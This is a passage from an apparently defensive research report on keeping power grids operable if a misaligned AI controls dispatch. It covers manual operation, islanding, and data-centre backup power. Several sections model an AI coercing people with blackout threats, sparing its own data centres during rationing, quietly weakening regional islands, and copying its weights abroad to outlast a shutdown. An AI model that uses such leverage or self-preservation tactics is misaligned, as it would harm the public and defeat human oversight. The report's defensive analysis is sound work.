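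Choi and colleagues illustrate how operators once controlled frequency by phone and did their calculations by hand, but this method is slow. Suppose a system has 60 power stations and each call takes two minutes. One dispatcher would need two hours to give every station a new target, and six dispatchers would need 20 minutes, whereas software can update them all every five minutes. Dispatchers would probably give most stations a fixed output for several hours and ask a few flexible ones, ideally hydropower plants, to follow the frequency. Some of FERC's utilities also have a small backup program that calculates area control error from separately transmitted readings.

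Operators who get information more slowly need wider safety margins. The three lines in the earlier example could securely carry 1,000 MW to their city. If the flow might rise by 10 per cent between telephoned readings, operators would have to keep it below 1,000 ÷ 1.1, or 909 MW. Power stations inside the city would have to supply the other 91 MW, even if they cost more to run. Operators would also lose the usual fine optimisation of costs.

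The North American Transmission Forum (NATF) warns that a grid run by hand would be less efficient and less reliable, and that companies could not keep it up indefinitely. The people who drive to substations to read meters are often the same people who repair equipment. Existing emergency plans also may not cover such a long event.

### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

The best-known test of manual operation began with a cyberattack in Ukraine one winter afternoon. Attackers broke into three regional electricity distribution companies and used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations, hitting all three within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information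 about threats. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 15:35.

The companies sent staff to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The companies' SCADA was still infected, so they ran their networks without it.

Restoring power to customers took much less time than restoring the control systems. On 25 February 2016, 64 days after the attack, an alert published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described all three companies as still running "under constrained operations". This shows that local networks can supply their customers for at least two months without their normal automation, though the companies were not necessarily still doing everything by hand.

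Ukraine's crews had an easier task than staff running a whole transmission grid by hand would have. The attack hit local distribution networks but the main grid kept working, so crews only had to reconnect customers to a live supply. Other people and machines kept the frequency steady. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

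SANS also cautioned that utilities that depend more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The Ukrainian companies were automated enough for outsiders to open their breakers remotely, but they still had the staff to close them again.

The attackers also flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. Crews running the grid by hand rely on spoken instructions, and an AI that can make phone calls could try to flood phone lines in the same way or imitate a dispatcher. Crews would need a way to confirm who was giving them instructions, such as calling back on a separate radio network.

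### How many people would it take?

Consider a hypothetical transmission company with 400 substations and 50 crews. If each visit takes an hour and a half, including the drive, the time for one action at every substation is

**(400 ÷ 50) × 1.5 hours = 12 hours**

With SCADA, an operator can send a command to any of these substations in seconds. Crews who need 12 hours for a round could not adjust the network to follow demand, which usually rises and falls within a day. The company would have to choose an arrangement of lines that was safe at any hour and change it as little as possible, which is another reason for wide margins.

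A utility could respond faster by keeping one person at every substation around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so each post would need 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Staffing 400 substations would take about 2,000 people. In an emergency, 800 people could cover them, with two working 12-hour shifts at each site, but only until they needed days off.

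Few companies would try to staff every site. Utilities told FERC's researchers that they would not necessarily send someone to each substation, or keep people there throughout a restart. One utility has planned to staff some base substations around the clock. Crews from these would inspect other substations along fixed routes, and visit the rest only if something seemed wrong. If 80 of the 400 substations in the example needed continuous cover, the company would need about 400 people instead of 2,000.

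The people sent to substations don't all have to be specialists. Some utilities would ask line workers or construction staff to take readings, so that the people who know how to switch equipment could move on to the next site. One utility was planning refresher training for this unfamiliar work, and another had made videos of individual substations for people who don't normally work there.

By the same measure, Kyivoblenergo would have needed about 15 crews to visit its 30 substations within three hours. A regional company can find that many, but doing so would be harder in a national emergency, because neighbouring companies that normally lend crews would need those crews themselves.

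### When control-room software fails

Operators sometimes lose their software, which gives them some practice in working without it. North American rules require the organisations that run the transmission grid to have both a plan for losing their main control centre and a backup that doesn't depend on it. The backup must be fully working within two hours, and operators must test it every year for at least two hours.

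But a second centre may not help against a fault in software that both centres use, as the failed backup server in Ohio showed. If a company ran the same AI in both centres, the AI would still be there after operators moved to the backup. They would need to be able to start the backup without it.

NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) examines 220 failures of energy management systems (EMS) that lasted at least 30 minutes.

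| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 88 | 74 | 58 |
| Of these, loss of SCADA | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Median duration | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 62.5 minutes |
| Failures that cut off customers | None | None | None |

Part of the fall in the total is probably due to a change in a reporting rule in April 2019, after which many companies seem to have stopped reporting partial failures. Losses of SCADA, the most disruptive kind of failure, rose slightly. In 2020 some companies responded more slowly because they had split shifts between two control centres or sent support staff home during the pandemic without planning properly for it.

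Many of the failures had mundane causes. NERC traced 67 of the 203 failures it had fully analysed to management and organisation, the largest category, and 16 of the 220 to a loss of power supply. Automatic generation control failed only twice, both times because of software bugs introduced by a routine update. Such problems continue. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new guidance on an incident in which SCADA switched to its backup, and on a loss of telecommunications caused by poor oversight of a contractor.

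None of the 220 failures interrupted supply or disconnected a generator or line, so a grid can run for an hour without some of its software. They are much weaker evidence that it could run that way for a week. Nearly half were failures of the state estimator or the program that simulates possible faults, and operators still had live readings and remote control. Most of the rest affected one company, whose neighbours could still see part of its network. Nobody was trying to mislead the operators, and technicians were usually close to a repair.

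The failures are also too rare to keep operators in practice. Transmission companies reported 70 losses of SCADA over the three years. NERC counted 341 such companies in 2021, so each could expect to report one about every 15 years.

### Practising under attack

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a programme called RADICS from 2016 to 2020 on restarting a grid while an attacker was still inside its computers. The programme aimed to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. DARPA built a small grid for it on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, where researchers could disconnect from the public supply.

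Defense One (2018) reported that operators in the exercise of 1 to 7 November 2018 had to bring power to an important site, substation by substation, from the one utility still running. CyberScoop reported that they also had to synchronise two mock utilities as new attacks arrived. They worked with live 13.2-kilovolt lines in bad weather. In E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, the programme's manager, Walter Weiss, said he wanted to make the exercise as painful as possible to find the limits of the tools.

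Realistic conditions exposed weaknesses that laboratory tests had missed. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, said in the University of Illinois's *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* that some of the tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency.

In the last of seven exercises, in October 2020, three mock utilities had to work out how to supply one another. Volunteers from real utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, a job the researchers had previously done themselves. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) counts this handover as a key achievement and concludes that the tools can catch threats on a grid. But it gives no restoration time to compare with the goal of seven days. The volunteers also worked on a few miniature substations with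 a team of researchers nearby, so they had far more help than a utility would have in a national emergency. T&D World noted that several utilities had never worked together to restart a real grid under cyberattack.

Some of the tools would be useful against a misaligned AI. Weiss pointed out that an attack can make a grid report false information. For example, it might report that a substation has power when it doesn't, so nobody would think to restore it. A related DARPA project developed a sensor that picks up the faint radio signals a control device gives off and uses machine learning to detect whether the device is running its normal software. The sensor doesn't have to rely on what the device reports.

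DARPA also found that engineers without SCADA or an energy management system might spend days or weeks building a usable model of a large grid from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that can do this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. If utilities kept such a tool on computers the AI had never accessed, they could restore one of the most valuable parts of the control room without reconnecting the rest.

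### Why this fallback may be weakening

Knake is more doubtful than the utilities FERC studied that people could manage without the control room's software. He writes that most experts think the US grid's complexity would make it difficult to switch to manual operation, and that some newer systems might not allow manual control at all. Neither view is conclusive, because Knake doesn't name the experts and the utilities were judging their own abilities. FERC did find that most of the eight utilities had never practised a restart without SCADA.

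The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't use. The automation also tends to fail in unusual conditions, when the person taking over needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge observed that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Someone who started in a control room at 23 in 1983 would now be 66, so most of the operators she described have probably retired.

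Later research suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

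AI may have a similar effect on medical specialists. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the introduction, doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

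Neither study looked at grid operators. If their skills fade in the same way, crews might still be able to close a breaker by hand, but control-room staff might find it harder to decide which one to close. Tools that rank alarms or review maintenance requests take over this kind of judgement. An advisory AI could therefore make manual operation harder even if it controls no equipment.

Staffing is another concern. Most substations are normally unstaffed, so someone would have to travel to each one that needs manual control. NERC's 2026 review of long power-station outages found inexperienced project managers and too few staff among the causes, according to the blog of Qualitrol, which sells grid-monitoring equipment. This is only indirect evidence about control rooms, but power stations would have to supply many of the people for manual dispatch.

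Small batteries and solar inverters (the electronics that connect panels to the grid) would also be hard to operate by hand because there are so many of them, and more staff would hardly help. For example, it would take 200,000 home batteries of 5 kW each to provide 1,000 MW. If a crew needed ten minutes to reach and switch each one, 50 crews working without a break would need almost 28 days to switch them all once.

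Operators could instead disconnect a whole district at its substation, but that would also cut off the people who live there. On a sunny afternoon the district might be supplying power to the rest of the grid, so disconnecting it could make a shortage worse. Many inverters respond to frequency and voltage by themselves. This helps if their settings suit the state of the grid, but not if they switch off, as small solar systems did in Spain.

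Wider margins may also be harder to find now. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC's 2026 reliability review found that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing its margin for error.

### Practice and a cruder grid

Companies can do much to slow this loss of skill. Control-room operators in North America need certification, and most large utilities train them on simulators that imitate a blackout. These simulators usually include a working copy of SCADA, so they don't prepare operators to work without it. FERC suggests turning off the simulator's remote controls and having a trainer enter each switching step a crew would do by hand. Operators would have to make decisions from spoken reports, but would still find out whether those decisions worked.

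By 2016, a few of FERC's utilities had begun running exercises without SCADA. They found practical needs that a written plan could easily miss, such as security escorts for crews and better forms for recording meter readings. Knake recommends requiring utilities to keep the ability to switch to manual control and to practise it every year.

Bainbridge noted that nobody can program a simulator with a fault nobody has thought of. This limit is especially important with an AI that causes trouble on purpose, since it might choose situations its operators had never practised. General skills, such as noticing that two reports can't both be true, would be more useful than rehearsed responses to particular failures.

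People could also run a much simpler grid than the software does. In the three-line example, wider margins shift 91 MW to power stations inside the city. Assuming those stations cost $50 more per megawatt-hour, the extra cost is about $109,000 a day. That equals the cost of a one-day blackout for around 760 people, at the $143 per person per day derived from GovAI's scenario. A whole grid would face many such costs at once, but most customers would be far better off with an inefficient supply than with no power.

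A grid run by hand cannot always meet full demand, however. On a mild day, operators might supply everyone by using stations that normally sit idle. During a heatwave or a severe frost, there might be no spare stations, and the wider safety margins would force operators to ration power.

Operators would need to run the grid by hand only until technicians had built a control system they could trust. FERC's utilities have teams that would start building it while other staff restored supply. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to keep copies of critical software, with digital fingerprints that reveal any later change, and to be able to rebuild their systems from blank computers. If a misaligned AI had been in the control room for a year, last month's backup might contain its changes, and a matching fingerprint would only show that nobody had altered the copy since it was made. Technicians would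 need a copy from before the AI arrived, and they would have to update its map of the grid by hand before relying on it.

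## Can parts of the grid separate and keep their own power?

A region can disconnect from the main grid and supply its own power, which engineers call islanding. Several regions have done this for weeks. The region needs working controls and enough generation for its customers, and it has to separate before a collapse reaches it. If a misaligned AI were disrupting the grid elsewhere, islanding could stop the disturbance from spreading to the region over the wires.

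Operators can plan a separation for years and choose a quiet hour for it, but in an emergency, relays cut the lines within a fraction of a second. The resulting island may have far too much or too little generation. A microgrid is a much smaller island, such as the local network of a hospital or military base, with its own generators or batteries and a switch that disconnects it from the public grid.

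### What an island needs

At least one source in the island has to set the frequency and voltage for the others to follow. Large spinning generators can do this, but most solar inverters can't. These inverters measure the grid's alternating current, feed in power in step with it, and switch off when it disappears, partly to protect people repairing the lines. A house with solar panels therefore usually loses power in a blackout, even when the sun is shining. Newer grid-forming inverters, usually connected to batteries, can set frequency and voltage.

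An island also needs fast controls, because it has much less inertia than a large grid. Suppose a storm cuts off an area that uses 800 MW, while its own power stations produce 600 MW and have no spare capacity. If those stations are rated at 600 MVA and have an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency at first falls by

**(200 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 600) = 2.1 Hz per second**

Within a second the frequency would be about 2 Hz below normal, close to the point where power stations disconnect to avoid damage. If they disconnected, the whole island would lose power. To prevent this, relays would have to cut off 200 MW of demand almost at once, leaving a quarter of customers without power. If operators then rotated the cuts, each customer would be without power for six hours a day. A 200 MW battery that lasts two hours could postpone the cuts and give people some warning, but it would not remove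 the shortage.

Relays normally disconnect whole districts, and rooftop solar makes the effect harder to predict. If the homes in a district use 50 MW and their panels produce 30 MW, disconnecting the district reduces the island's net demand by only 20 MW. Power Magazine reports that the experts who investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal want load-shedding schemes to take this into account.

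Finally, to rejoin the main grid, the island needs a way to match its voltage and frequency closely to the grid's, as operators do when they join islands during a restart.

### Separations that operators planned

Until February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania relied on the Russian-run grid to keep their frequency steady. Litgrid, Lithuania's system operator, says the three countries disconnected from that grid at 09:09 on 8 February. They joined the continental European grid through Poland at 14:05 the next day, according to *Baltic states synchronise transmission grid with continental Europe* (Latief, 2025). They ran on their own for about 29 hours in between.

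The three governments reported in the Council of the European Union's *Successful synchronisation of the Baltic electricity systems* (2025) that the switch did not affect consumers. Preparing for it took 15 years. Grid operators built or rebuilt more than 500 kilometres of high-voltage lines and installed large batteries and synchronous compensators, which are spinning machines that provide inertia and voltage support without generating power. European Union grants of more than €1.23 billion covered 75 per cent of the investment, so the total was about €1.6 billion, or roughly €270 for each of the region's 6 million people. At GovAI's rate of $143 per person per day, two days of total blackout would cost about as much. But the money also paid for a permanent connection to Europe, so a region that only wanted to be able to island in an emergency might need to spend less.

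Ukraine and Moldova planned a similar test but had to stay disconnected for much longer. Ukraine meant to run separately from 24 to 27 February 2022 to prepare for joining the European grid, according to CMS's *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*. Newsbase's *Ukraine, Moldova synchronise power grids with Europe's ENTSO-E area* reports that Moldova had also disconnected from the Russian grid. Russia invaded hours after the test began, and the two countries' joint grid stayed separate for 20 days.

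Ukraine's system operator said in a statement in Industrial News that the system was stable on 2 March, with consumption of 13.9 GW. This was a severe test, because Russian forces also occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station and the Kakhovka hydropower station, according to *Ukraine's Power Network Integration with EU ENTSO-E* by Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. But the war closed factories and drove people abroad, which lowered demand and probably made the system easier to balance.

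Ukraine asked for an emergency connection on 27 February, and Ukraine and Moldova joined the European grid on 16 March. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe successful synchronisation with Ukraine and Moldova power systems* (2022) credits this speed to earlier studies in a project that began in 2017. The Baltic states and Ukraine had prepared for years, chose when to disconnect and could trust their own control systems. A region disconnecting to escape an AI's interference might have none of these advantages.

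### South Australia, 31 January 2020

South Australia had no time to prepare when a violent storm brought down transmission towers in neighbouring Victoria, as the Australian Energy Market Operator's *Final Report* (2020) describes. The damage separated South Australia and a corner of western Victoria from the rest of the eastern Australian grid. That corner included a power station, two wind farms and an aluminium smelter, which disconnected at the moment of separation, removing its entire 450 MW of demand.

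WattClarity's *January 31 Followup* puts the sudden imbalance in 2020 at 40 per cent of South Australia's demand of about 2,600 MW. This was larger than the imbalance that brought down the state's grid in September 2016, but it was a surplus of power rather than a shortage. Controls can reduce a surplus by turning generators down, while a shortage can only be met by using spare capacity or cutting customers' supply. In 2020 the frequency peaked at 51.11 Hz and the separated grid kept running. Relays disconnected several wind farms, and three large batteries began absorbing power within half a second.

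AEMO then kept the island running for 17 days, until builders put up temporary towers. A taskforce of grid companies, the smelter's owner and the battery maker Tesla met every day to work through the risks. If the smelter or the power station supplying it had failed alone, the rest of the island would have faced a large surplus or shortage of power. The operators therefore arranged the connections so that a fault would disconnect both together. At first they kept the batteries about half full, ready to absorb or supply power, and they left several wind farms switched off. The island was secure but wasted a good deal of cheap electricity.

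The separation also cut Victoria off from the power stations on the other side of the break, so AEMO had to call on up to 185 MW of emergency reserves there that afternoon and evening. If many regions with plenty of generation separated to escape a misaligned AI, the regions left behind might have to ration power.

Large grids can also split without serious harm. On 8 January 2021, a cascade divided continental Europe's grid into two areas for 63 minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, and no major loss of supply followed.

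### Why Spain and Portugal could not survive alone

The grids of Spain and Portugal survived a separation less than four years before they collapsed. ENTSO-E's *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021 update* (2021) shows that Spain was importing 2,500 MW from France when the link failed. The frequency fell to 48.65 Hz, and relays in Spain disconnected 1,995 MW of pumps at hydropower stations and about 3,068 MW of other demand. The separation lasted 33 minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *A short outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021* (2021), and the disconnected customers then got their power back.

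| | 24 July 2021 | 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's trade beforehand | Importing 2,500 MW from France | Exporting about 5,000 MW in all |
| Where the trouble began | On the connection with France | Inside Spain, with rising voltage |
| Generation at separation | Enough to stabilise the island after load shedding | More than 2,500 MW already lost, and more disconnecting |
| Result | Reconnected after 33 minutes | Complete blackout within seconds |

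A region that is exporting power should be able to run separately more easily, since it starts with a surplus. Spain's surplus did not help in 2025 because the cascade was already under way there when relays opened the alternating-current lines to France. Load shedding had stabilised the island in 2021, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

One earlier precaution made the island's position slightly worse. Gouverneur (2025) notes in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that, to calm the oscillations before the blackout, operators had set the direct-current link to France to carry a fixed amount of power. The link therefore kept exporting Spanish power for about three seconds after the other lines to France opened.

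Separating earlier would probably not have prevented the blackout in Spain, because it would not have removed the excess voltage. Portugal might have had a better chance of keeping its power, since none of its generation had disconnected by 12:33:18. But it would have needed enough generation of its own and an automatic scheme that could detect the danger in Spain within seconds.

### How much demand could islands supply?

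Whole regions can sometimes supply nearly all their own demand, as South Australia did, but microgrids can meet very little of a large country's demand. The US Department of Energy's database listed nearly 700 microgrids in early 2023, with about 4.4 GW of capacity. Peak demand in the United States is roughly 750 GW, so they could have met about 0.6 per cent of it. Even if their capacity has doubled since then, they could meet only a little over 1 per cent.

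The United States has far more small, dispersed energy resources than these microgrids use. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, cites a government projection of about 380 GW in 2025. That nominal capacity is half of peak demand, but much of it could not run in an island. If all 380 GW were solar panels producing an average of 20 per cent of their capacity, they would supply 76 GW on average and nothing at night. Most would also need a grid-forming battery or generator to work without the main grid.

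How long an island lasts depends on how much electricity it has to supply. An average American home uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so a typical 13 kilowatt-hour battery would run it for less than half a day. If the household used only a fridge, lights and an internet connection, at perhaps 4 kilowatt-hours a day, the battery would last about three days. Solar panels could keep the power on for much longer by recharging the battery, if the inverter can work without the grid.

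Hospitals and military bases mostly depend on stored fuel. US accreditation rules require hospitals to plan for 96 hours without help from their community, but hospitals don't have to store enough fuel to last that long, and their plan may be to evacuate. US Army policy is for bases to sustain critical missions for 14 days. A base that meets this target could outlast the week-long outage in GovAI's $100 billion scenario, but a hospital with four days of fuel would need a delivery.

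These supplies could still reduce an AI's leverage by much more than their share of electricity demand suggests. A community that can keep its hospital, water pumps and emergency telephones running can refuse the AI's demands for longer, even if most homes and businesses have no power. The benefit depends on whether the right buildings have backup power and whether staff have tested it under full load.

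### A million devices and a few suppliers

Stockton argues that dispersed solar, batteries and control systems can make the grid harder to attack. An enemy who could once cause a blackout by disabling a few large sites would have to disrupt far more sites. Grid-forming batteries might also help restart the grid and restore power sooner to hospitals and military bases. He recommends government incentives for microgrids that use AI, partly to convince China that an attack on the American grid would achieve little.

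But he does not think dispersed equipment is enough. The country would still need large gas, nuclear and hydropower stations to meet demand when the sun and wind are weak. He also warns that many small systems share weaknesses that an attacker could use to shut them down in several regions at once. Most American states have no mandatory cybersecurity rules for this equipment. The companies that combine it into virtual power plants often know little about cybersecurity, and they increasingly use AI to control the equipment.

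His first argument works only if the devices can fail independently. A manufacturer or aggregator may monitor its home batteries, update their software and send them instructions from cloud servers. If four companies control a million batteries this way, an attacker needs access to only four control systems to reach them all. At 5 kW each, 600,000 batteries could supply 3,000 MW, equal to the loss that ENTSO-E uses as its standard test for continental Europe.

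South Australia's separation showed that equipment from one manufacturer can respond to a disturbance in much the same way. AEMO studied data from a sample of solar systems built to the country's newer technical standard, which required them to stay connected when the frequency rose. In South Australia, 91 per cent of the sampled systems from one manufacturer disconnected, compared with about 13 per cent of all the newer systems in the state's sample. The manufacturer's systems disconnected without any command, because they shared some fault in design or configuration and met the same disturbance at the same moment. A faulty update or a hostile instruction sent to every device could have a similar effect, even if the devices were in different islands.

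Some cloud-connected equipment may stop working properly when it loses its internet connection, which is likely in a long blackout. Other equipment can run on its own but still obeys remote commands when connected. Backup communications would help with the first problem but could make the second worse by giving a misaligned AI in the supplier's control system a more reliable way to reach the devices.

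### When separation weakens an AI's hold

Islanding reduces an AI's leverage most when people in the island control its generators and can block instructions from outside. They could then refuse the AI's demands without waiting for engineers to remove it everywhere else. The AI might also lose some influence over neighbouring regions if the island had spare power and its operators could safely connect a few of them.

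Splitting the grid into islands helps much less if the same AI runs every island. Opening the lines stops a disturbance from spreading through the grid, but it doesn't block commands sent over a data network. The separation could even trigger copies of one model to defect in every island at once. To prevent this, the local controller would have to use different software or be simple enough for engineers to check completely.

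An AI could also weaken an island before it separates from the grid. Suppose local power stations could supply all 800 MW in the earlier example, but the AI schedules a quarter of that capacity to stay off because imports are cheaper. This would look like ordinary cost-saving until the area separated and had to cut off 200 MW of demand. People could limit this risk by setting a minimum level of local generation that the AI cannot change. That costs money every day, as it did in South Australia, where AEMO kept conventional generators running for security.

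An AI that controlled the lines between regions might threaten to cut off a city that imports most of its power. Local control of the switch would not protect such a city, because it needs the connection. A region that exports power would be in a stronger position and might be able to disconnect first.

Power Magazine reports that the mandatory black-start tests recommended by ENTSO-E's panel would also check whether power stations can run in an island. A region worried about a misaligned AI could go further and disconnect its suppliers' cloud servers during such a test, so that its operators learn which equipment still works and which they can control.

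## Would an AI that cut the power also cut off itself?

Most data centres take their electricity from the public grid, so an AI that blacked out a region might also shut down the computers it runs on. People could therefore treat the threat as a bluff. This reasoning is strong if the blackout would be long and cover every place where the AI runs. It is weaker if the AI has backup power or copies on another grid, and weaker still if the AI can confine the outage to other people.

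### How long a data centre lasts without the grid

When its grid supply fails, a data centre runs on batteries for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators store enough for one to three days. Some sites that mainly train AI models have less backup, because a training run can resume from its last saved state.

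Data centres in Virginia made this switch on a large scale on 22 July 2026. After a fault on one line, sites using about 3,800 MW left the grid within two minutes and moved to backup power, according to PJM, which operates the grid across 13 states. The event showed that backup supplies can take over at this scale, but the sites returned to the grid within half an hour, so it did not show how long those supplies would last.

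Fuel is the main limit. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW data centre needs

**100,000 kW × 24 hours × 0.27 litres = about 650,000 litres a day**

If the site starts with two days of fuel, it needs another 3.2 million litres, or about 95 road tankers of diesel, to last through the week-long outage in GovAI's $100 billion scenario. People would have to fill and drive the tankers while hospitals and water companies competed for the same fuel.

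The table gives rough figures for how long different users can manage without the grid or any deliveries.

| User | Typical endurance | What runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre with diesel generators | One to three days | Fuel |
| Hospital | Two to four days | Fuel |
| Town water supply | About a day, or longer if the pumps have generators | Water in towers and tanks |
| Household without a battery | Hours | Heat, chilled food, phone charge |
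| Household with a battery, running only essentials | About three days | Battery charge |

A data centre can run without grid power for longer than most households and perhaps some hospitals. An AI could therefore impose a blackout of a day or two on millions of people and still have its computers running. After a week it would be in a much worse position, unless somebody kept delivering fuel. It would also need cooling, which at some sites depends on mains water, and working communications to make demands or send commands.

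### On-site power plants and copies elsewhere

Some companies are building gas power plants beside their data centres, often because a grid connection would take years. In July 2025 the health department in Memphis gave the AI company xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines, with a total capacity of 247 MW, at its data centre there. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 US data centres in early 2026 whose developers planned to build their own power plants. Their combined capacity was about 56 GW, but many of these plants may be finished late or never built because buyers now wait a long time for turbines.

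A gas plant could keep a data centre running for weeks because it does not depend on tankers. But the pipeline that supplies it may lose pressure in a wide blackout, and people could also close a valve on the pipe.

An AI could avoid the problem by running somewhere else. The United States has three main grids, and Europe and Asia have their own, so even an enormous blackout would leave most of the world's computers on. Copying a model takes little time. If it has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, a link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in

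**8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds**

or about 13 minutes. Finding enough computers to run the copy is harder. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, the research organisation Epoch AI found about three-quarters of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though its data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. An AI that blacked out the whole United States might therefore lose most of the hardware suited to it. It could still carry on with a few copies abroad, where companies may already be running the same model for their own customers.

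A blackout also doesn't erase an AI. The model remains on disk and can run again when power returns, if people choose to restart it. The objection assumes that each AI system would try to keep its own computers running, but an AI's goals might not require this. A copy in Virginia might accept being off for a month, or for good, if copies in Ireland continued to pursue the same aim.

Besides electricity, today's AI systems depend over the longer term on people to repair cooling equipment, replace failed chips and make new ones. An AI that ruined the economy of the country where it ran would disrupt the maintenance and chip supply it relies on, even if its data centres never lost power.

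### Threatening a blackout and causing one

An AI gains the most from threatening to cut the power if it never has to do so. Once the power is out, staff start restoring it without the AI, so the AI's bargaining position gets worse every hour. But people have little reason to give in if they think the AI would back down.

Suppose people refuse a demand. A simple way to describe the AI's choice is that it gains by causing the blackout only if

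**q × G > L**

where *q* is the chance that people give in once the power is off, *G* is the value of the concession to the AI, and *L* is what the blackout costs it. If the concession is worth 100 and the blackout would cost the AI 40, it needs at least a 40 per cent chance of success. If it can keep its own data centres running and the cost falls to 5, a 5 per cent chance is enough. This is why the threat becomes much more credible when the AI can bear the outage or confine it to others.

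An AI that expects people to shut it down anyway would also lose little by cutting the power, so announcing a plan to remove it could make its threat more credible. People would be safer if they withdrew its access to equipment before telling it that they intended to replace it.

Even a doubtful threat can have some effect. People who are weighing up a demand compare its cost, *C*, with the expected harm of refusing:

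**p × H > C**

Here *p* is the chance that the AI carries out its threat, and *H* is the harm if it does. A 10 per cent chance of the $29 billion blackout in the earlier example would be an expected harm of $2.9 billion. That might justify a small concession, though *C* also includes the danger of further demands. People could lower *p* by sending crews to take over the controls.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a related tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A country that threatens a war that would destroy it too may not be believed, but it can credibly threaten to raise the risk of one. An AI with authority over dispatch could similarly threaten to run the grid with too little reserve. This would be easier to believe than a threat to cause a total blackout, because on most days the grid would keep running. Operators would also have time to restore the reserve by hand.

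### Keeping its own supply on

An AI that rationed power could largely avoid harming itself, because the grid would keep working and the AI would decide who goes without. It could spare its own data centres, and other customers might hardly notice.

In the earlier rationing example, a region needed 10,000 MW and had only 8,500. Suppose data centres account for 1,000 MW of that demand, and operators share the cuts equally within whichever group bears them.

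| Who bears the shortage | Daily outage for other customers |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including data centres | 3.6 hours |
| Everyone except data centres | 4 hours |
| Data centres first, then everyone else | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The AI's favouritism deprives other customers of only 24 minutes of power a day compared with equal sharing. It wouldn't look unusual, because utilities normally ration power by switching off local circuits that serve homes and shops, while the largest data centres connect directly to high-voltage lines. An investigator might find that the AI had followed established practice.

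The last row shows the opposite policy, in which operators disconnect the data centres first. This would cut the outage for everyone else by almost two-thirds, and the data centres could start their generators. These sites are therefore an obvious choice to disconnect in a shortage, regardless of anyone's views on AI.

### Who can disconnect a data centre?

People have several ways to cut a data centre's supply. Its own staff can open switches inside the building, the utility can open a breaker at the substation, and the system operator can order the utility to do so. An AI in charge of dispatch could obstruct the last of these by ignoring the order or warning falsely that losing so much demand at once would endanger the grid, but it could not stop a crew from opening the breaker by hand.

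Texas has one of the clearest laws on the subject, Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025. It covers customers that use at least 75 MW at one site, though the state's Public Utility Commission may set a lower threshold for its connection rules. The law provides three ways to reduce these customers' demand.

| When | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT expects an emergency | Customers that have agreed to take part | ERCOT pays them to use less |
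| Other reserves are running out | ERCOT instructs the utility | The utility tells sites with substantial backup generation to start it or use less grid power |
| ERCOT orders rationing | ERCOT sets the total cut, and utilities carry it out | Utilities can cut off large sites connected after 31 December 2025 |

For the last of these, the utility must agree on a procedure and install any necessary equipment before it connects the site. It must also coordinate the cut with the customer as far as possible. The law exempts certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities.

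Senate Bill 6 deals with power shortages and gives nobody the authority to disconnect an AI for misbehaving. Telling a site to use its backup generators would also leave the AI running. But the law ensures that utilities have a tested way to cut off new large sites in Texas, which people could use in another kind of emergency if they had the legal authority. The same equipment would be less useful if the AI controlled the commands to it, and an AI could also misuse it to cut off a rival's data centre.

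Energy Central's *PJM tries to ease threats to grid from supersize data centers* reports that PJM was considering a similar approach, disconnecting large new data centres before ordering rolling blackouts. During a heatwave in summer 2026, PJM warned data centres for the first time that it might ask them to use their own generators, but it never made the request, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*.

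### When data centres drop off by themselves

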